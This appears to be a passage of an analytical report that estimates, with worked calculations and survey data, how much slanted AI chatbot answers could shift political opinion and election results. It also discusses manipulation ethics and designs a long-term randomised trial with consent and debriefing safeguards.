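An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a shift in opinion. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm promoted conservative content and showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views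 of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The switch did not significantly change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This matters for the Facebook and Instagram results because those users had used the algorithmic feed for years, and removing it for three months could not show how it had affected them earlier. This is another form of the pretreatment problem. A trial that took a slanted assistant away from long-standing users might also find no effect, even if the assistant had shifted their opinions when they first started using it.

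### How AI answers differ

Some differences between AI answers and cable news raise the estimate, and others lower it. A Fox News viewer hears about the same few subjects every night from presenters who openly take sides, while an assistant's user asks about recipes, spreadsheets and medical symptoms, and may ask about rent caps twice in a year. Most of the first answer's effect would then fade before the second. Hopkins and Mummolo found that frames have little effect beyond their own issue, so slanted answers on ten different subjects are closer to ten single exposures than to one exposure repeated ten times.

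Reach works in the opposite direction. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If such an op-ed changed the minds of a tenth of its readers, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. A widely used assistant can answer the same question for a much larger share of the public. People choose news channels partly because they agree with them, so much of a slanted channel's audience already shares its views. But an assistant that people choose for help at work reaches supporters of every party.

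Repetition might also come from the user. Lecheler and colleagues cite an experiment by Druckman and others in which people who had seen one frame then looked for more information that matched it and found later competing frames less persuasive. A reader whose first answer focused on sitting tenants may follow up with a question about evictions rather than landlords. The second answer could be fair to that question and still deepen the original slant.

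An assistant's slant may also change before its effect has time to accumulate, since Cen and colleagues found that models' political answers drift. The formula treats *e* as constant, which is a safer assumption for a television channel with a settled editorial line than for an assistant whose developer regularly replaces the underlying model.

Only trials in which people use chatbots for weeks or months can show the net effect of these differences. Such trials are feasible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. But they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and did not compare slanted answers with balanced ones, so the trial provides no value for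 either *e* or *r*. For now, both must be estimated from experiments with news articles, op-eds and single conversations.

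## Working out an estimate with numbers

No trial has followed people through months of slanted AI answers, so any overall figure has to combine results from separate experiments. The estimate covers two hypothetical people. One asks an assistant a single question about a little-known subject. The other asks about a familiar partisan issue once a month for six months and then votes on it.

For a single answer, the calculation is a chain of multiplications:

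remaining shift = effect of one answer × familiarity × competition × share left after a month

Familiarity allows for how well readers already know the issue, and competition allows for messages they see from the other side. Both are multipliers between 0 and 1, where 1 means no reduction. For repeated answers, the calculation also needs an estimate of how far the effects add up.

### The inputs and where they come from

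Some inputs come from an experiment with ordinary AI text, some from experiments with other kinds of text, and some are guesses.

| Input | Status | Obscure topic (low, central, high) | Familiar partisan issue (low, central, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one default answer (d) | Measured for two historical events | 0.07, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.14 |
| Subtlety of the slant | Already in the measured effect | 1 | 1 |
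| Familiarity and party loyalty | Borrowed from studies of persuasion | 1 | 0.33, 0.5, 1 |
| Competing messages | Assumed | 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Share left after a month | Borrowed from news articles, op-eds and persuasive AI messages | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| How far repetitions add up | Assumed, between two news experiments | Not needed | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The first row comes from Shu and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's default summaries with Wikipedia. In applying it to current assistants, we assume that their answers are about as slanted as GPT-4o's were in 2024. If they are half as slanted, and the shift in opinion is proportional to the slant, every result below would be half as large.

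The low value for retention comes from the Dutch experiment on care for the elderly, in which 29% of the effect remained after two weeks. At that rate of decay, about 7% would remain after a month. The high value comes from op-eds and from messages written by GPT-4o, which both still had about half their effect after a month. A subtle slant gives readers less to remember than an op-ed does, so 0.3 seems a better central value than 0.5.

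The multiplier for competition has the weakest support. In Lecheler and de Vreese's repetition experiment, a full opposing article sometimes eliminated nearly all of the first article's effect. The 0.75 is a guess at how much of an answer's effect would remain amid a campaign's ordinary mix of messages.

### Discounts that must not be taken twice

Framing experiments gave about d = 0.2 for one clearly slanted text against a neutral one. That figure would have to be reduced for a subtler slant, and halving it would give 0.1. Shu and colleagues' default summaries also give about 0.1, but their slant was already subtle, because nobody had asked the model to favour a side. Halving that figure to 0.05 would therefore adjust for subtlety twice. The figure also doesn't need halving to account for opposed frames, because the summaries were compared with Wikipedia, not with text slanted the other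 way.

Party loyalty gets no separate multiplier either, because the experiment's average already includes partisans' resistance to unlabelled text. The familiarity multiplier also covers some of that resistance, because people tend to know where their party stands on familiar issues. The calculation leaves out distrust of the assistant, which would probably lower the average only slightly.

Competition and retention also overlap. People in the follow-up surveys had spent days or weeks reading the news and talking to friends, so the share of the effect that remained already reflects some competition. The high case therefore makes no further deduction for competition.

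### One answer about an obscure topic

Suppose someone asks about a little-known proposal to change a zoning rule, and the answer leans towards the change. Familiarity and competition both have a multiplier of 1, because Shu and colleagues' events were also obscure and their readers heard nothing from the other side before giving an opinion. The central calculation is:

straight after reading: 0.10 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

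a month later: 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading (d) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Rise in support from 50% | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| A month later (d) | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Rise in support from 50% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

In the central case, 54% of readers would support the change just after reading a slanted answer, compared with 50% after a balanced one. A month later, the difference would be about one reader in 80. The low column uses all the low inputs and the high column uses all the high ones, so the true effect is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

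### Six months of questions about a familiar issue

Now suppose a state votes on a rent cap in early November. A resident asks an assistant about it at the start of each month from May to October, and every answer leans the same way. The central effect of one answer is:

e = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375

If *r* is the share of a shift that survives for a month, and *a* is how far repetitions add up, the shift just after each answer is:

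new shift = e + (a × r × previous shift)

When *a* is 1, each answer adds its full effect to whatever remains of the earlier ones. When it is 0, an answer only restores what has faded. The two experiments on repeated news frames pointed in different directions, so the central case uses 0.5:

after the first answer: 0.0375

after the second: 0.0375 + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0375) ≈ 0.0431

after the third: 0.0375 + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0431) ≈ 0.0440

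after the sixth: about 0.0441

on voting day, a month later: 0.0441 × 0.3 ≈ 0.013

Nearly all the growth in the effect comes from the second answer. So little of each answer's effect lasts until the next one that the last three add almost nothing.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one answer (d) | 0.012 | 0.0375 | 0.14 |
| After the sixth answer (d) | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.28 |
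| Rise in support from 50% | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 10.9 points |
| On voting day (d) | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.14 |
| Rise in support from 50% | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 5.5 points |

The high figure for voting day is more than a hundred times the low one, which reflects how little is known about long-term use. The high figure requires that familiarity and competition don't reduce the effect at all, that half of each shift remains from one month to the next, and that the effects of repetition add up in full. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these conditions, but it would be surprising if all of them held.

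### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. The starting point is the central result for voting day, 0.53 points.

| Input | Values tried | Shift on voting day |
|---|---|---|
| Share left after a month | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.16 to 1.00 points |
| Familiarity and party loyalty | 0.33 to 1 | 0.35 to 1.06 points |
| Competing messages | 0.5 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.70 points |
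| Effect of one answer | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.74 points |
| How far repetitions add up | 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.64 points |

Retention changes the estimate by the largest factor, about six. The calculation applies it twice, between answers and again between the last answer and the vote. Someone who asked the last question on the eve of the vote instead of a month earlier would vote with a shift of about 1.8 points.

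Whether repetitions add up matters much less than one might expect, but only because the questions are a month apart. If 30% of a shift survives for a month and it fades steadily, about 74% survives for a week. If the same person asked every week and voted a week after the last answer, the shift on voting day would be 1.1 points if repetitions only restore what has faded and 4.2 points if they add up in full. For a frequent user, whether repetitions add up is therefore the most important unknown after retention. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on Shu and colleagues' experiment, calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, which would require later answers to add to the shift.

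Probably few people ask a chatbot about the same issue every week. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 24% used a chatbot at least once a day, but only 13% ever used one to get news.

The table understates the uncertainty in one input. The range of 0.07 to 0.14 reflects two ways of reading Shu and colleagues' result, and leaves out sampling error. With sampling error, the true effect of their default summaries could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27. Those values would put the shift on voting day between 0.05 and 1.4 points, a wider range than we get by varying retention. The top of that range is unlikely, because even an openly persuasive message has an effect of only about 0.25, but the bottom is harder to rule out.

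### How many people ask AI about elections

Only people who see slanted answers can respond to them directly, so the effect on the whole population is:

population shift = share of people who use AI this way × average shift among them

Estimates of that share differ by a factor of five. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms. The National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center put the figure at 40%. CITP cites both figures and attributes the difference to how the question is asked.

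Chance can't explain a gap that wide, since the margin of error on Pew's figure is only 1.5 percentage points. Pew asked about one set of elections, and some people will have used a chatbot only after the survey ended. Broader questions produce much higher numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults why they used chatbots to learn about politics. About 56% said they never did, leaving 44% who did at least occasionally. That group includes people who once checked a rumour about a politician. The question also began "When using AI chatbots", which may have encouraged some people to pick a reason.

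caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which an intermediate share, 15%, said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Stated intentions predict behaviour poorly, so this is compatible with Pew's lower figure in October. A share of 8% is more suitable for estimating the effect on a particular election, though something closer to 40% may suit a slower effect on political opinion in general.

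Even 8% is too high for most single issues. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, in the same October survey, 76% of the people who used chatbots for election information wanted to know candidates' positions. Another common purpose was finding out about registration, polling places or postal voting, where there is little to slant. Of these users, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, but that is only about 3% of all adults. This 40% is unrelated to the 40% in the NCoC survey.

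Records of what people ask chatbots support this picture. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on queries to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and people asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments.

Counting people who read AI summaries in search results raises the share exposed. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they ever read the summaries at the top of a results page. These readers can't be left out, because Xu and colleagues found that one-sided summaries shift attitudes even when the same page links to both sides. But caucusai points out that nobody knows how many political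 searches on Google produce an AI summary. On the generous assumption that all of that 60% read summaries about the rent cap as often as the monthly user asks about it, and with the same slant, the central result would be a shift of about 0.3 points in the whole population.

### From users to the whole population

If slanted answers raised support for the rent cap by 2 percentage points among users, support in the population would rise by 0.16 points with Pew's share and 0.8 points with the NCoC share. The same multiplication gives the results for the two worked cases:

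| Shift among users | If 8% of adults are users | If 40% of adults are users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points, for illustration | 0.16 points | 0.8 points |
| Obscure topic, straight after reading (central, 4.0 points) | 0.32 points | 1.6 points |
| Familiar issue, voting day (low, 0.05 points) | 0.004 points | 0.02 points |
| Familiar issue, voting day (central, 0.5 points) | 0.04 points | 0.2 points |
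| Familiar issue, voting day (high, 5.5 points) | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |

The second column counts everyone in the NCoC figure as someone who asks about this issue every month. That figure includes people who have used AI for political information only once or twice, so the real shift should be smaller than the one in the column. Both columns also leave out people who hear a slanted point from a user instead of from the assistant, and no experiment measures how often that happens.

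### Slants that cancel and slants that do not

The multiplication assumes that every user receives the same slant. But CITP found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers slightly towards the user's own party, and these slants mostly cancel out when added up across users.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are Democrats, 70% of whom support the rent cap, and half are Republicans, 30% of whom do. A lean that everyone receives raises support by 1 point in both groups. Personalisation then moves each group half a point towards its own side, so support ends up at 71.5% among Democrats and 30.5% among Republicans. Overall support rises from 50% to 51%, as it would have with the common lean alone, but the gap between the parties grows from 40 points to 41.

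The cancellation is only partial when one party has more users or responds more strongly. With 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, personalisation would add 0.1 points to overall support:

(0.60 × 0.5) − (0.40 × 0.5) = 0.1

An audit that measured only total support would miss most of the effects of personalisation. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns that a chatbot may select points that push people further the way they already lean, so that they become more confident without learning much.

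For now the effect of personalisation looks small. CITP measured a shift in slant of about 0.08 points on its seven-point scale. If the answers everyone receives were one point from neutral, and opinion responded in proportion, personalisation would have 8% of the effect of the common lean. If the common lean moved users by 1.8 points, personalisation would then move each side by about 0.14 points and widen the gap between the parties by about 0.3.

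Slants in different products can also cancel out. In the May 2026 test of news questions, for example, Grok tilted right and ChatGPT tilted left. But in Pew's February survey, 44% of adults said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini and 8% for Grok, so a lean in ChatGPT affects the total far more than an equal and opposite lean in Grok.

### What this means for a close election

A vote on the rent cap itself is the simplest case, because a change in support can directly change how people vote. With a million voters and Pew's share of users, the central estimate for the familiar issue is that there would be about 420 more yes votes and 420 fewer no votes, changing the margin by about 840 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. With the NCoC share, the margin would change by about 4,200 votes, or 0.4 points. Only a few statewide votes are that close.

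caucusai argues that even the 15% of voters who plan to consult chatbots could decide a close race. This is possible, but the 15% are people who may read an answer, and only a small fraction of them would vote differently because of its slant. At the central estimate, that group would change the result by about 0.08 points of support. The same poll also found that only 9% of voters who were undecided between the parties for Congress were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. If this holds in general, the people who are easiest to tip are the least likely to ask.

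For an election between candidates, the estimate needs another step, because a change of view on one policy may hardly affect the vote, as Berk found in Germany. In Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis, the average effect on behaviour was about a quarter of the effect on attitudes, or about 7% after one correction for publication bias. These ratios would reduce the 420 votes to about 110 or 30. Most of the behaviours in those experiments were not real votes, so the ratios show only that the drop from changed views to changed votes could be large.

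Slanted answers may shift opinions more in local races than in famous ones. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for down-ballot races with little news coverage. These races resemble the obscure topic, where the estimate is highest, and people may ask just before they vote, which leaves the effect little time to fade. Answers can also be lopsided even if the model has no political lean. When a West Virginia voter asked ChatGPT about immigration in his state's Senate race, it had a long record to describe for the sitting senator but much less information about her challenger.

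If 8% of voters read an AI answer about a little-known race on the eve of the election, and that answer favoured one candidate as strongly as GPT-4o's default summaries favoured one view of a strike, support for the candidate would rise by about 0.3 points. In a county race with 20,000 voters, that is 64 people switching sides, which would change the margin by 128 votes. This estimate is based on the assumptions that opinions about a candidate move as easily as opinions about a strike, that all of the 8% ask about that race, and that they vote the way they answer a survey afterwards. A party label on the ballot would probably reduce the shift.

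## Testing a claim of harm and designing the missing study

News coverage of Shu and colleagues' experiment on historical summaries led to an entry in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs this public database. The entry, *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions*, classifies the findings as an incident, meaning an AI system has caused actual harm. An AI model wrote the reasoning for this classification, including the words "the harm is occurring (opinion shifts measured)". A notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

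According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models produce such entries by sorting about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, and GPT-4o makes the final decision on whether an event is an incident, a hazard or neither. If the OECD was still using that model, GPT-4o was judging the harm done by its own summaries. The entry is therefore weak evidence of what the OECD thinks, but many people would also infer harm from a measured shift in opinion.

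*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions that the monitor uses. An incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard only has to be something that could plausibly do so. Under these definitions, damage to democratic processes can count as harm to communities, which is the category the entry uses. But "hazard" would have been easier to defend, because the measured event was a shift of 0.1 points on a five-point scale among people who had agreed to take part in a survey.

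### What the inference assumes

Inferring harm from the measured shift requires five assumptions: the slant occurs in ordinary use, its effect lasts, the effect survives exposure to other sources, it changes behaviour, and it leaves people worse off. Someone who gives each assumption an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

The evidence is strongest for ordinary use. Shu and colleagues found a liberal lean in GPT-4o's default accounts of similar events, and it persisted when they stopped instructing the model to answer as a historian and teacher. But they wrote the requests themselves, so the experiment can't show how often real users receive such accounts.

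Recent evidence on duration comes from openly persuasive chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI had an effect of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. About 15% of the initial effect remained, which is near the bottom of the 10 to 50% range that the estimate uses for one month. These people had been free to read and talk about the issues in the meantime, so the later figure already includes some competition from other sources. The effect of a milder slant might fade even faster.

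AI can change behaviour too. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to support one of eight causes. The conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing a real petition with one's name and email address. But the models urged people to take those actions, which an account of a 1919 strike would not do. Such effects may also be brief. In the research on AI and expert persuaders, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

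Measuring opinion alone can't show that readers are worse off. Readers of the default summaries also learned more facts than readers of Wikipedia, so those who came to think better of strikes may simply have been better informed. Calling the change a harm requires a standard, such as whether the new opinion rests on a false belief or whether the reader would abandon it after hearing the other side properly. A study can test both of these, but not the view that hidden influence wrongs readers whatever they end up believing.

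### Whether modest effects compound

Daniel Karell, senior author on Shu and colleagues' study, made the remark on AlphaGalileo that modest effects "could compound" for frequent users. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because participants read two summaries in one sitting. The published article makes no claim about repeated use.

"Compound" could mean that the effects of answers on one issue add up, and the experiments with repeated news articles gave mixed results on whether this happens. It could also mean that answers on strikes, rents and school curricula gradually change a person's whole outlook, which would require more spillover between issues than Hopkins and Mummolo found. In the strict sense, as with compound interest, it would mean that each answer makes the next one more effective, perhaps because the user has come to trust the assistant.

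There is little evidence on this strict sense. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), no study has systematically investigated how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models. Participants often first use the AI system in the experiment, so they have had no chance to adapt to it. Regular users might rely on an assistant more because it is agreeable and sounds confident, or less because they have caught its mistakes. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, also treats the build-up of influence over routine conversations as an open question.

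The philosophers Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, warn against treating repeated exposures as independent rolls of a die. Suppose a slanted answer has a 2% chance of changing a reader's mind. If every answer were a fresh roll, the chance that at least one of 50 answers would succeed is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

But perhaps 2% of readers are open to the argument and the other 98% are not. Fifty answers would then change the minds of the same 2% as one answer. An experiment with a single answer can't distinguish these two cases, although the number of people persuaded differs by a factor of 32 after 50 answers.

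Researchers can follow people over repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset from 770 Italian adults who talked to AI models in four waves, producing over 30,000 turns. But these were persuasive conversations held for a study, and four sessions are much less exposure than months of ordinary questions.

### Harms that depend on size, and objections that do not

Slanted answers alter an election only if they change enough votes, and they widen polarisation only if they increase the gap between the parties, so both claims of harm depend on the size of the effect. Many critics object instead to how a technology influences people and whose interests it serves, and these objections don't depend on such figures. Susser and Grimaldi (2021) argue in *Measuring Automated Influence* that a highly effective influence technology can be acceptable and an ineffective one harmful.

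The best-known objection of this kind concerns hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, and it includes framing among the methods. The paper argues that the basic harm is to the process of deciding, so manipulation harms people even when it leads them to eat better or save more, though a greater benefit can sometimes justify that harm. On this account, a company that secretly tuned its assistant to favour rent caps would wrong its users even if rent caps were good policy.

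Default slant fits this definition poorly because it may be unintended. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, since people can manipulate others openly, for example with a guilt trip. He also objects that if only successfully hidden influence counted, whether an act was manipulation would depend on whether the victim spotted it. Governments might then respond by educating victims instead of restraining manipulators. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. This covers more cases but still requires an aim. If OpenAI did not aim to make readers approve of strikes, GPT-4o's default summaries were not manipulation under either definition.

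Readers may still have a complaint even if nobody planned the slant. Susser and colleagues want people to act for reasons they recognise as their own, and an unnoticed slant can interfere with that. But unnoticed influences are everywhere, and some, like the order of paragraphs in an encyclopedia, don't wrong readers. The complaint is more convincing when readers couldn't detect the slant even if they looked for it, as with the biases that Betley and colleagues could find only by comparing many answers.

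A different objection concerns power. Karell contrasted Wikipedia's emphasis on openness about how people edit its entries with the opaque development of chatbots, and called companies' ability to shape opinions "an unsettling thought". Benn and Lazar make this worry more precise by describing "stochastic manipulation", in which an intervention has a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a noticeable effect on a large group. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals, but worry mainly that it gives a few people great power over whole populations. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, similarly argue that the wrongs of political targeting and disinformation campaigns can't be reduced to effects on individuals.

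The power objection requires some evidence that companies could shift opinions if they chose to, but it doesn't require today's default answers to have any effect. The experiments with prompted slant provide that evidence, since strongly slanted texts shifted attitudes by about d = 0.2. Competition from other assistants and the risk of exposure limit this power, but neither makes companies accountable to the public.

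These objections also depend partly on the size of the effect. Benn and Lazar hold that manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to a much worse choice. They also point out that believing other citizens are being manipulated can damage democratic debate, even when the belief is exaggerated. This is a reason to be careful with labels such as "incident", because people who come to think that chatbots have programmed their opponents have less reason to listen to those opponents.

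### A small shift across many users

People who worry about elections can reply that a small effect is enough if it reaches many voters. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is close to the number needed in 2016, when Donald Trump won the state by about 44,000 votes and would have lost it if some 22,000 of his voters had switched to Hillary Clinton.

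The more people read the answers, the smaller the effect on each reader needs to be. About seven million Pennsylvanians voted in 2024. If 8% of them, or 560,000 people, had used chatbots for election information, a net 3.6% of those users would have had to switch. If 40% had done so, a net 0.7% would have been enough. The central estimate for a familiar issue is a shift of 0.5 percentage points in support for a policy, and only some of that would carry over to a choice between candidates.

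The argument is therefore sound, but it needs evidence of how many voters read such answers, whether the answers push them in the same direction, how much of the shift remains on voting day, and how many changed opinions become changed votes. Bad weather could also decide a race that close. Slant in a popular assistant would be more worrying because it could favour the same party in one close race after another, but researchers would have to demonstrate that consistency too.

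### The missing study

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that records of real chatbot conversations are much more realistic than controlled experiments, but were not designed to show cause and effect. Survey experiments can show cause and effect, but they usually test only one artificial exposure. The missing study would randomly assign people to slanted or balanced answers in their own chatbot accounts and follow them for about six months.

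A browser extension could do this. The researchers would choose about ten issues in advance. Whenever a participant's assistant answered a question about one of them, a second AI model would write two versions of the answer with the same facts. One would keep the original's emphasis and order, and the other would give the two sides similar prominence. If the original left out a major point, both versions would include it, because otherwise the study would measure the effect of new information as well as emphasis. The extension would then show the version assigned to that participant's group. Before the study began, Democratic and Republican raters would check sample pairs for differences in slant and content.

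Comparing the assistant's usual emphasis with a balanced version tests the slant people encounter in normal use, without exposing anyone to more of it. Regular users may have absorbed that slant already, so some of the issues should be new, such as a recent bill that few people have asked about.

The researchers should assign each participant to a group only when that person first asks about one of the issues. If they assigned everyone at the start and only a quarter ever asked, an effect of d = 0.05 among those who asked would shrink to 0.0125 when averaged over everyone assigned, and the study would need 16 times as many people to detect it.

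Participants would keep using whatever newspapers, websites and other assistants they liked. Researchers would survey them at enrolment, after one, three and six months, and a month after the extension stopped changing answers. The surveys would cover many topics, so that people couldn't easily guess which ones mattered to the study. A three-item attitude scale like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used in Britain would work.

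To measure behaviour, the researchers could offer petitions from both sides of each issue and let participants donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign. American voting records show who voted, but researchers would have to ask people how they voted.

Two additions would test claims that the main comparison can't. The first would test whether the effect builds with repetition. Some participants would get the usual emphasis in their first relevant answer and balanced versions from then on, and would be compared with participants who kept getting the usual emphasis. The second would test whether slant leaves people worse off. After the last survey, everyone would read a full briefing with the best case for each side, then answer again. If the gap between the groups closed, the slant had probably led some readers to opinions they no longer held after reading both sides.

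### How many people it needs

The necessary sample follows from how precisely a study can measure a difference. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, in units of *d*, is about √(2/n). A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result (80% power), the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total:

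d = 2.80 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The table also gives the number to recruit if 30% drop out.

| True effect (d) | Shift from 50% support | People per group | Recruits for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.6 percentage points | 800 | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 percentage points | 6,300 | 18,000 |
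| 0.02 | 0.8 percentage points | 39,000 | 112,000 |
| 0.013 | 0.5 percentage points | 93,000 | 265,000 |

With about 480 people per version, Shu and colleagues had roughly a 58% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14. The last row is the central estimate for a familiar issue on voting day. A university team could perhaps recruit 18,000 people, but recruiting 265,000 would almost certainly require an AI company's cooperation. Social media companies have taken part in large trials. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes one on Facebook that tested whether seeing that friends had voted motivated users to vote.

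Adjusting for people's answers in the enrolment survey can reduce these numbers. If the correlation between their first and last answers is ρ, the adjustment multiplies the necessary sample by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a familiar issue, the multiplier is 0.36, so the study would need about 2,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 and about 33,000 to detect 0.013. Extra groups, such as the one for compounding, would raise the total, and the difference that repetition makes may be smaller than the main effect.

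Dropout could also bias the result if slanted answers annoyed some people into leaving. The researchers who compared AI with expert persuaders checked that return rates were similar after AI and human conversations in three of their studies. They then tested whether the AI's advantage would hold under different assumptions about missing participants. The new study would need the same checks.

### Reporting a null result

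"No significant effect" could mean that the slant is harmless or that the study was too small. Suppose two studies each estimate an effect of 0.01. With 800 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.11, so the true effect could be as large as the central estimate for a single answer on an obscure topic. With 6,300 per group, the interval runs from about −0.025 to 0.045, which rules out an effect of 0.05 but not 0.02.

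The researchers should therefore decide in advance what size of effect would matter and report whether the interval excludes it. If they chose 0.05 and the true effect were zero, the larger study would have an 80% chance of excluding an effect that large in the direction of the slant. If it did, they could fairly say that six months of the assistant's usual emphasis shifted support by less than 2 percentage points in an evenly divided public. Saying that slanted AI answers do not influence opinion would go too far, because the study kept the facts the same and so didn't test omission.

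A null result also means little if the two groups barely differed in what they read. The report should give the number of relevant answers per person, the raters' scores for slant and separate results for each party. After the final survey, the researchers could show some participants an openly persuasive article. If that had no measurable effect, the survey questions were probably too insensitive to detect the effect of subtler slant.

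### Consent and debriefing

Participants have to know that researchers will alter their assistant's answers, but telling them may change how they respond. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that randomly assigned some people to see a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI, and the warning helped protect them. But Naaman says in The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) that neither a warning beforehand nor one afterwards helped in the autocomplete experiments.

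Researchers could state in the consent form that the extension will change the order and emphasis of some answers on public issues, that it will add no false claims, and that some answers may favour one side. They would not name the issues or reveal the participant's group. Both groups would read the same form, so comparing them would still be fair. But participants would have been alerted to possible slant, so the measured effect might be smaller than the effect on ordinary users. Researchers could estimate the difference in a short separate experiment that randomly varied the strength of the warning.

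The extension would also see people's political questions, which are sensitive. It could do the matching and rewriting on the participant's own computer and send the researchers only the issue, the date and the version shown. Participants should be able to switch it off at any time.

Naaman's experience suggests that just telling people afterwards that some answers were slanted may not undo the effect. A proper debriefing would show participants the answers they received next to the balanced versions and explain which points the slanted answers gave more space. The two-sided briefing in the final survey would also help, and because participants answer again after reading it, the researchers could see whether any effect remained. If it did, they would owe those participants a further correction. For issues on a ballot, the debriefing should reach people before they vote, even if that means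 giving up the measurement on voting day.
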